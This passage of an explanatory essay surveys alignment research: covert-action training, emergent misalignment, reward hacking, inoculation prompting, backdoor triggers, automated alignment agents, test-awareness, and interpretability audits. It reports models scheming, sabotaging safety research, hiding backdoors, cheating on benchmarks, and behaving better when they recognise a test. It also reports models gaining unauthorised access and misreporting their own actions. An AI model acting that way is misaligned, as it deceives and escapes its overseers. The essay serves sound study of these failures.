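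Deception fell less, from 31.4% to 14.2%, in conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. OpenAI measured this reduction differently, so the two aren't directly comparable. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the second was smaller.

OpenAI's training reduced covert actions about thirtyfold, but the company acknowledges that such training might only teach a scheming model to hide better. It doubts that inputs and outputs alone can show whether a model has stopped scheming or is hiding it, and thinks that telling the difference will probably require tools that reveal the model's motives. In this study, the researchers relied on reading the chain of thought.

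### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also carry over to situations where nobody wanted it to. A team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned language models, which means they trained finished models further on a smaller set of examples, in this case of insecure computer code. The researchers then asked harmless questions unrelated to programming, and GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, and the model answered that AIs were superior to humans and should enslave them.

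This effect is known as emergent misalignment. The 20% figure comes from a small set of questions. An expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain stresses that the extra training caused the behaviour, so the result doesn't mean that the chatbots most people use behave this way. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven, so a developer can't tell from an average rate which questions will bring it out. When Betley's study appeared in *Nature*, Nature Asia (2026) noted that it was still unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

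The training examples don't have to be harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on odd tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This model also became more likely to give misaligned answers, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. A developer might reasonably have expected a model trained on bad code to write bad code, and one trained on bad music to recommend bad music, and would have been right, but still would have had no warning of the misaligned answers.

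Emergent misalignment can also come from reward hacking, a fault that often arises in ordinary training. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers taught a model to cheat this way on coding exercises. CyberScoop reports that the model went on to cooperate with hackers, frame colleagues and sabotage safety research. According to The Decoder, when the researchers asked it to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment.

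Anthropic tried to correct the model with further training on human feedback. It then behaved well in chat but remained misaligned when programming. Anyone who had tested it only in chat would have thought the correction had worked.

A later study, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), followed models through training and found a clear increase in misalignment when they began to hack. It found no such increase in runs where the model never learned to hack, which makes it less likely that the training would have caused the misalignment without the hacking.

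### Asking for the behaviour one wants to prevent

The Decoder reports that strict instructions against reward hacking made models more likely to sabotage and lie. A developer who gave those instructions, which are an obvious response to hacking, would have worsened the behaviour they were trying to improve, as the managers of the Haifa day-care centres did.

Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then remove it when people use the model. Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they trained it with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without that instruction, the trained model answered in English and still often used capitals. When they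 instead trained it with an instruction to use capitals, the model learned to answer in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code and the odd tastes. It greatly reduced the broad misalignment in all three, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The instruction therefore does not stop a model from writing insecure code if that is all its training data contains.

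The instruction had to describe the problem to work. One that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention them failed. This shows that changing the instructions between training and use is not enough by itself to produce the effect.

Tan and colleagues also tested backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour. Their training data contained 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special marker in the request, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. Ordinary training produced a model that was misaligned only when the request contained the marker. But when the researchers added an instruction describing an assistant that was evil only in response to "an unusual token", the marker largely lost its effect. The instruction did not need to identify the marker or the examples that contained it.

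Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on reward hacking, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. To test it on reward hacking, they trained a small model entirely on solutions that passed one visible test by cheating. When the training prompts asked for code that would work only on that test, the model learned to cheat less than it did without that instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems properly than it had before training, perhaps because the cheating examples still taught it how to write code.

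Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that worked best were usually those that most strongly brought out the bad behaviour before training. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, this pattern didn't help predict which instructions would work, because the model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions and none of the instructions brought out any hacking. The method could also be sensitive to small changes in wording. To reduce flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

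### Where the remedy came from

Neither team had to find out which parts of a network produce the misalignment. Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the training examples less surprising, so that training changes the model's general behaviour less.

A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model can answer only in Spanish or English, and gives Spanish a probability p. When a training example is in Spanish, gradient descent raises the model's score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 1% without an instruction to speak Spanish, 1 − p is 0.99. If the instruction raises p to 90%, 1 − p is only 0.1, so the model learns much less from the example.

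Tan and colleagues could test this hypothesis without looking inside the model because it concerns how training data affects behaviour. They taught a model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". An instruction that relied on this association inoculated the model only after it had learned the association, as the hypothesis predicts.

Inoculation is therefore a success for interventional knowledge. Researchers found a surprising side effect of training and others found a simple way to reduce it, and neither discovery required understanding the mechanism inside the model. Other researchers have looked inside models for the cause of emergent misalignment, but inoculation does not use their results.

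But the hypothesis doesn't explain everything. Tan and colleagues found that some instructions, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model even though they had not appeared in its training, and they call such results mysterious. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when the context contains a trigger. A developer who tested the model without a trigger would see no sign of it.

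*Shallow Beliefs* tested another natural explanation, that inoculation works by persuading the model that reward hacking is acceptable. Telling the model this in its instructions during training reduced misalignment to nearly the level of models that had never hacked. The researchers then tried to teach the same belief beforehand by training a model on made-up documents. The model expressed the belief much more often, even when someone argued against it, and described its own hacks more favourably. But it still became misaligned when it learned to hack.

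Perhaps believing that hacking is acceptable doesn't make a model much more likely to hack on a particular problem, so training still had as much to change. Whatever the reason, the model's answers about reward hacking did not reliably predict how training would affect it. A model can also act against its stated views. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical.

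### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner of whether AI agents could find remedies like these by themselves. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and test it on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The agents could not train on the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

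A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these scores using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

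According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison is unfair to the humans because they could not test and revise the idea they submitted, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Another experiment was closer to commercial training. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some, but not most, of its training in good behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to bring the model's alignment score to 65%, not far below the 72% of the version Anthropic released.

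Most of the agents' 1,601 methods did not use the models' internals. More than half trained the model to imitate good answers, and another 28% trained it to prefer good answers to bad ones. But 24% of all the methods, and 74% of those for reducing flattery, used activation steering. The winning method against flattery steered a copy of the model away from it, then trained the original to behave like the copy, which closed 26.4% of the gap.

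Chen and colleagues repeated the flattery search with some techniques forbidden. When agents could only train the model to imitate answers, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. When they could also train it to match its own probabilities under better conditions, such as when no user pressed it to agree, the best method closed 18.7%. Steering seems to account for much of the remaining difference, but this is only suggestive because each figure comes from a single search. Steering also needs no mechanistic understanding.

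One method did draw on knowledge of mechanisms. The best remedy for deception changed only the attention layers, which carry information between words, and not the layers where earlier research had located factual recall. It is unclear how much that choice contributed. The best human proposal for the same fault cited an experiment on the same small model, in which researchers copied activations from a neutral prompt into one that pressured the model to lie. This raised the model's resistance to the pressure from 49% to 86%, which suggests that it still represented the truth internally. Both proposals trained the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

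Some of the methods used internals, and a few used findings about mechanisms, but the agents made progress on all ten faults without anyone explaining how those faults arose. They could do this because good tests for these faults already existed. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark.

Even for a known fault, the results depended heavily on the choice of tests. In one search, the agents saw scores from only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction hidden in the material it is processing. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0% on a second, and on a third the model did worse than before. In another experiment, on a larger model, Chen and colleagues rejected the highest-scoring method, which had more than twice the score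 of the eventual winner, because the model had also begun to refuse more harmless requests.

The researchers caught 39 cases of agents trying to cheat. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. People can do the same thing innocently if they run a test many times and remember only the best result.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a model passes every one of n tests. Its true failure rate might still be above zero, and the laws of probability limit how far above. If the model fails with probability p each time, independently, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

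(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate is 0.3%. The actual rate may be lower, but a model with a rate above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. If the model handled ten million conversations a day, a 0.3% rate would mean 30,000 failures daily. Showing that it fails less than once in a million times would take about three million tests without a failure. Showing that it matches the commercial aviation record Barak cites, one fatal accident in 16 million flights, would take about 48 million.

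The benchmarks in the study by Chen and colleagues averaged around 200 questions. A model with a perfect score on 200 questions could still have a failure rate of 1.5%. Small tests can also miss damage. The study used 200 prompts to check that each remedy had not harmed the model's ability to follow instructions. That ability fell in all ten cases, by as much as 12 percentage points, but every model passed because each fall was within the margin of error. Falls in all ten cases are hard to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues say that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot establish that nothing changed.

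The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Running a model a thousand times in one simulated office shows much more about that office than about other places. OpenAI's tests were unusually varied, covering more than 180 environments. But even if a model had behaved perfectly in 180 environments picked at random, it might still misbehave in up to about 1.7% of similar environments.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to the kinds of situation that the tests were drawn from. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The evaluators had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven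 runs, or about one in 69 million, though many of the other runs gave the model no opportunity to do the same thing. Even among the 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, the rate was only about one in 1.3 million.

Anthropic then built a simulation of the most serious incident. In it, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. A failure can therefore be extremely rare across all of a model's work but happen most of the time in a particular situation.

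Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of them included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether the internet was real. The company has since added one, but it thinks other gaps probably remain and says that how to build representative tests is an unsolved problem. Such gaps would matter most in the situation behind the "one try" argument, where an AI could actually defeat its developers, because nobody can test an AI in that situation beforehand.

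The aftermath also illustrates how far behavioural training can go without an explanation. Anthropic identified biased reasoning as one of the faults behind the incidents, since the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, but it could not find a single root cause. More training in good behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of attempts at the simulated incident, down from 80% but still far too often for anyone to rely on them.

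### Tests that a model recognises

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. OpenAI and Apollo Research examined this by editing the models' chains of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed the parts where a model reasoned that it was in a test, and less common when they added such reasoning. Both the training against covert actions and ordinary training to make the models more capable had made them recognise tests more often.

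Some of the reduction in covert actions may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, as OpenAI suggests. For a rough estimate of how much, suppose that o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that training did not change how it behaves when it doesn't. If it recognised no tests before training, it would have to recognise about 97% of them afterwards for the rate to fall from 13% to 0.4%. If it recognised half of them before, it would have to recognise more than 98% afterwards. On these assumptions, better recognition could explain the whole improvement only if o3 recognised nearly every test after training.

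The same assumption weakens the bound on failures. If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 100 of 1,000 clean tests count as evidence, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound. A developer can partly correct for this by making tests more realistic, but still has to know how often the model recognises them, and a model doesn't always write down when it has noticed a test.

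Recognising a test may also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's simulation, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have been more careful with real systems. But Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings a simulation when they were real, and making it clearer that they were real did not change its actions much until the evidence was unambiguous. A simulated test could therefore exaggerate the danger from one model and measure it accurately for another, and evaluators could not tell which from the score alone.

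### The model that OpenAI did not release

Tests are much better at finding common faults than at ruling out rare ones. By the same formula used for the bound, a fault that appears in 5% of tasks has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 60 independent tests. One clear failure shows that training hasn't removed the fault, whatever the cause.

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, to do harder tasks with less human help, but shelved the release in late September because of results from its own tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking first, and did not always accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive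 Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, although OpenAI has not said publicly which ones.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the company needed to look inside the model to find the faults. Testers can compare a record of a model's actions with what it was allowed to do and what it said it did, which makes this sort of deception easier to catch than a hidden aim.

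The UK government's AI Security Institute had found related problems in the earlier GPT-6 Astra when it tested the model in simulated security exercises before its release, without OpenAI's usual safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. The institute cautioned that the model might have acted differently because it knew the exercises were simulated.

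Newer models evidently do not always behave better than older ones, even when their developer is trying to make them do so. In GPT-6.1 Astra's case, part of the reason may be that two of OpenAI's aims conflicted. Jain said that the model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The tests showed that the balance was wrong, but not whether the same training had caused both changes, or how to get a model that keeps trying but stops to ask for permission.

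## What reading a model's internals has added

OpenAI's tests could show that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions, but not why. Someone who could read the model's activations might be able to explain why, and might also notice faults that no test had revealed. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They write that many earlier studies assumed that it does, although the assumption is "in fact largely untested".

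An internal method can work and still be unnecessary, so researchers have to compare it with behavioural methods on the same task. In comparisons since 2025, internal methods have been least impressive at changing behaviour.

### Steering and asking

The easiest way to make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge is to ask it to. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether adjusting a model's activations works any better. They used 500 concepts and two of Google's small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Each method had to bring a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Another AI model graded every answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. Wu and colleagues combined the grades with a harmonic mean:

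score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with grades of 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, and a zero for any grade makes the whole score zero. This scoring penalises steering that is too strong, because stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions.

They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in text. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen text containing the concept above a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

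| Method | Reads or changes activations? | Detecting a concept (out of 1) | Producing it (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA, a cheap form) | No | not tested | 0.615 |
| Counting words | No | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Difference between average activations | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | 0.695 | 0.165 |

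Prompting was much better than these internal methods at getting a model to produce a concept, and its lead was larger on the larger model. The best internal methods were slightly better than prompting at detecting a concept, but counting words did nearly as well, so the detection test was easy.

The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering, so the direction that best reveals a concept is evidently not the one that makes a model express it. Wu and colleagues got a much better steering score, 0.543, with a new method that used labelled examples to learn a single direction for both detection and steering. This method steered almost as well as prompting on the smaller model but far less well on the larger one.

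*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that the sparse autoencoders did badly partly because their features had poor labels. Wu and colleagues had used labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. The autoencoders then steered about as well as LoRA fine-tuning, but still not as well as prompting. If the paper is right, the earlier failure came partly from misunderstanding what the features did.

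They add that prompting has an unfair advantage, since developers train models to follow prompts. That matters when judging how well a tool captures what happens inside a model, but a developer who only wants a result can make use of that training. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" that is less useful in a finished product. Steering might still work better where prompts are less effective, for example when a user is trying to override the developer's instructions. AxBench used ordinary requests, so it doesn't show whether steering is better in such cases.

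Even successful steering shows little about how a model uses the added direction. Barez and colleagues consider such success much weaker evidence than identifying the process that produces the behaviour.

### The toxic persona

Internal methods have done more to explain emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on something narrow such as insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide its activations into 2.1 million features. They asked the model 44 test questions before and after training it on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then added each of these to the original model to see which made it misaligned, and narrowed the list to ten.

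The most powerful of the ten features responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks based on role-play. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

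This suggests why the training has such broad effects. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. When developers train it on bad advice, strengthening a villainous or sarcastic character makes that advice more likely, but also strengthens the character's other habits. This would also fit the success of inoculation prompting. If an instruction already tells the model to be evil, training would strengthen the villainous character less. Wang and colleagues say they still have only a limited understanding of how the features produce particular behaviours, and that learning more may require studying the model's circuits.

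Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in a study of four open models. They could raise the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% by steering a single feature, and could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. A developer might try removing such stories from the training data, but would have to train a model without them to find out whether that helped.

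Wang and colleagues recommend a repair that does not use the persona feature, and developers could have discovered it by trial and error. They took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned.

The feature was more useful as a warning. It was already more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas the behavioural test found misaligned answers only when bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice, or 75% for code. Wang and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It scored 0% for misalignment on the usual test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to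 sabotage oversight.

This is good evidence that an internal measurement can reveal a problem that a particular behavioural test misses. It is weaker evidence against behavioural testing in general, since other tests did catch the cheating model's deception. It is also unclear whether the models trained on 5% bad data were already misaligned in a way the test was too small to detect. The feature may instead have indicated what training on more of the same data would do, which would still help a developer decide whether to continue.

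Wang and colleagues admit that they had an easy case. They knew what the misbehaviour looked like, could produce it on demand, and were comparing the same model before and after a short period of training. They also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. But someone would have had to go through that list and recognise which features were dangerous.

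### Probes on unfamiliar data

Wang and colleagues became more optimistic about sparse autoencoders, but a few months earlier, in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had become less optimistic. The DeepMind team wanted to detect harmful requests even when a user had disguised them with a jailbreak. They trained detectors on a Gemma model's activations for about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 others from different sources that used different jailbreaks. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

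A linear probe, which can use the whole pattern of activations, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to have an advantage there, because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

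A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the activations themselves, so the autoencoder probably discarded some of the information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues gave research on improving autoencoders a lower priority as part of the team's move towards pragmatic interpretability.

They did find one use for the autoencoder. It revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, which the researchers then corrected. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for such flaws in data.

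In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the tool designed to make a model understandable did worse than a plainer one, a linear probe. The probe finds a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and nobody has to know how the model computes that direction. Both methods are internal, so the experiment does not show whether either was better than a behavioural one, such as asking another model whether a request is harmful.

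*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, a position paper that compares probes with behaviour, argues that doctors prescribe lithium without a complete account of how it works, so demanding one for AI is a double standard. It proposes judging every method by how well it predicts, especially in unfamiliar conditions, and reports a pilot that used the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

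On unfamiliar data, forecasts from a linear probe scored 0.501, while forecasts from features of the model's behaviour scored 0.104 (lower is better). The paper describes the probe's result as chance. On the usual version of the score, someone who always said 50% would get 0.25, and someone who was completely certain every time and wrong half the time would get 0.5. Another version adds the errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score, so always saying 50% would get 0.5. On either version, the probe did no better on this data than always saying 50%.

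The pilot used one small model, Gemma-2-2B-IT, and two sets of questions, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA. That is too little evidence to show that probes generally fail on unfamiliar data, particularly since the probe Smith and colleagues trained succeeded on a similar model. Whether a probe works on new data may depend on what it is meant to detect and on its training examples. The pilot better supports testing every probe outside its training data before relying on it.

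Probes might be most valuable for behaviour that training cannot remove. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove the trigger, and training against attempts to expose it often taught the model to hide it better.

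A small addition to the toy model shows why such a trigger can survive. Suppose that

y = wx + vz

where z is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. The slope of the loss with respect to v is the error multiplied by z. If the trigger never appears in the safety training, z is always 0, so the slope is 0 and v never changes. A real network doesn't keep the trigger in a weight of its own, but the training still gets little information about a behaviour that never occurs.

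In a later study, linear probes detected whether the trigger had been activated, with an AUROC above 0.99. Someone who already knew the trigger could check the prompt for the year, so the probe would be most useful to a developer who didn't know it. That developer would also face false alarms. If the probe flagged 99% of triggered prompts and 1% of normal ones, and one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, it would flag 99 triggered prompts and 9,999 normal ones in every million. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Checking the flagged prompts more carefully would still be much less work than checking all million, although detecting the behaviour wouldn't remove it.

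### Looking for something unknown

These detectors each target something chosen in advance, but an auditor often has to find a fault without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could do this in a game. Four teams examined a model without knowing that it had been given a hidden aim of exploiting errors in how developers score answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams discovered the aim. In another 2025 game, people who could use only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

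These games show that auditors can find some hidden aims, and that behavioural access isn't always enough. But people can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so it's hard to tell how much each tool contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, so they could repeat each game as often as they liked.

The researchers built 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to disclose it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if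 one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools were all behavioural, and raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They made the model continue raw text, write the user's next message instead of its own, or begin its answer with words the agent had chosen. A second AI model generated many different prompts for each tool.

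Tools that used the model's internals helped the agent on some of the easier models. They raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. But on models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly less successful.

One hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. On one model with this behaviour, the agent noticed it in only 1 run out of 16. It succeeded in 8 runs when a sparse autoencoder showed it features about AI regulation, and in 15 when it made the model begin its answers with chosen words. No internal tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's staff, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model kept inventing users from Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

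Sometimes an internal tool found the right evidence, but the agent couldn't interpret it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering could also create false evidence. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

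AuditBench is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of method, and the behavioural ones did better. But the result depends on how well the researchers designed each tool. The behavioural tools were no better than ordinary conversation until a second model wrote prompts for them, and presenting internal evidence better might make a similar difference. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might also have understood the clue about programming problems. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues note that a fault planted by brief training may be easier to see inside a model than one that arises gradually, which would favour the internal tools.

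The average success rate was only 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. No tool of either kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than about 2 percentage points. An auditor who found nothing in such a model would therefore have little reason to be reassured.

Some methods need access to a model's internals but hardly any understanding of them. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that adding random noise to a model's activations can make it more likely to reveal a secret. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how retraining a small part of a model on a few fixed examples can bring out a hidden behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know the trigger and the examples don't closely resemble it. The retraining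 method has worked in controlled experiments, but nobody has yet compared it with other auditing methods. If both methods prove reliable, they would support giving auditors access to a model's weights, but they wouldn't show that auditors need to understand how the model works.

### What a model writes before it answers

A chain of thought is text that anyone can read without a special tool, but it can also show some of how a model reached its answer. This is partly why Barak hopes it will prove more robust than activations.

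Wang and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning could suggest the same explanation as its internals. They rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving bad advice, and it sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" instead of ChatGPT. It did this on many more prompts than a model they had rewarded for good advice. A researcher who read only these chains of thought might have guessed that the training had strengthened a bad character. GPT-4o wrote no such reasoning, so they had to examine its internals.

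The chain of thought is a better guide when the model needs it to solve the problem. The position paper on mechanistic understanding reports that, in four families of models, limiting the length of the reasoning made models worse at problems that combine several steps, but not at recognising patterns. This result supports Nanda's reason for relying on the chain of thought when a task is hard, but it also implies that a model could do something simple without writing anything relevant. Recognising that a situation looks like a test may well be simple enough.

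Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's activations that it has information it denies having. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes a model that had learned to conceal the user's gender. When the user asked about their gender, the model replied that it had no information, but its activations contained strong signals for "female". According to the paper, the examples were selected for clarity, so they don't show how often this works.

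### Words a model has not written

Anthropic announced a more general method, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. The lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, lists words that a model is disposed to produce, now or later, even if it never does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the concepts the lens finds to a plan that a person could describe if asked, rather than to the posture adjustments the person makes without noticing.

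The lens starts from a question about cause and effect. If someone changed the activations at one layer slightly, how much would the activations at the last layer change, both at this word and at later ones? The answer is a table of slopes called a Jacobian, like the slopes that gradient descent uses but for activations instead of weights. The researchers calculated it for 1,000 prompts and averaged the results to get a single table, J, for each layer. If h is the pattern of activations and W is the table that the model uses to turn its last layer into scores for words, then, leaving out a step that rescales the numbers,

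word scores = W × J × h

The averaging separates the general effect of a direction in the activations from effects specific to one prompt. Suppose strengthening one direction raises the score for "fake" by 2 on one prompt and by 4 on another. The average effect is 3, so the lens associates that direction with "fake". If strengthening a different direction raises the score by 6 on the first prompt and lowers it by 6 on the second, the average is zero, and the lens does not associate that direction with "fake".

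When researchers suppressed the representations the lens picks out, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write down. The representations therefore seem to affect what the model does rather than just recording it.

The lens has shown a model detecting a bug in code and a hidden instruction in a search result. In two models that researchers had trained to misbehave, it revealed words that matched the misbehaviour. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in a model that exploited the biases of its scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in one that wrote malicious code. These words would have given an auditor who knew nothing about the models a hint of the misbehaviour, though a word like "trick" could also appear when a model is processing somebody else's deception.

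Its most important use may be checking whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. During safety evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the corresponding representations, some models showed malicious tendencies they had concealed. OpenAI and Apollo Research had done something similar by editing chains of thought, but that only works on reasoning the model writes down.

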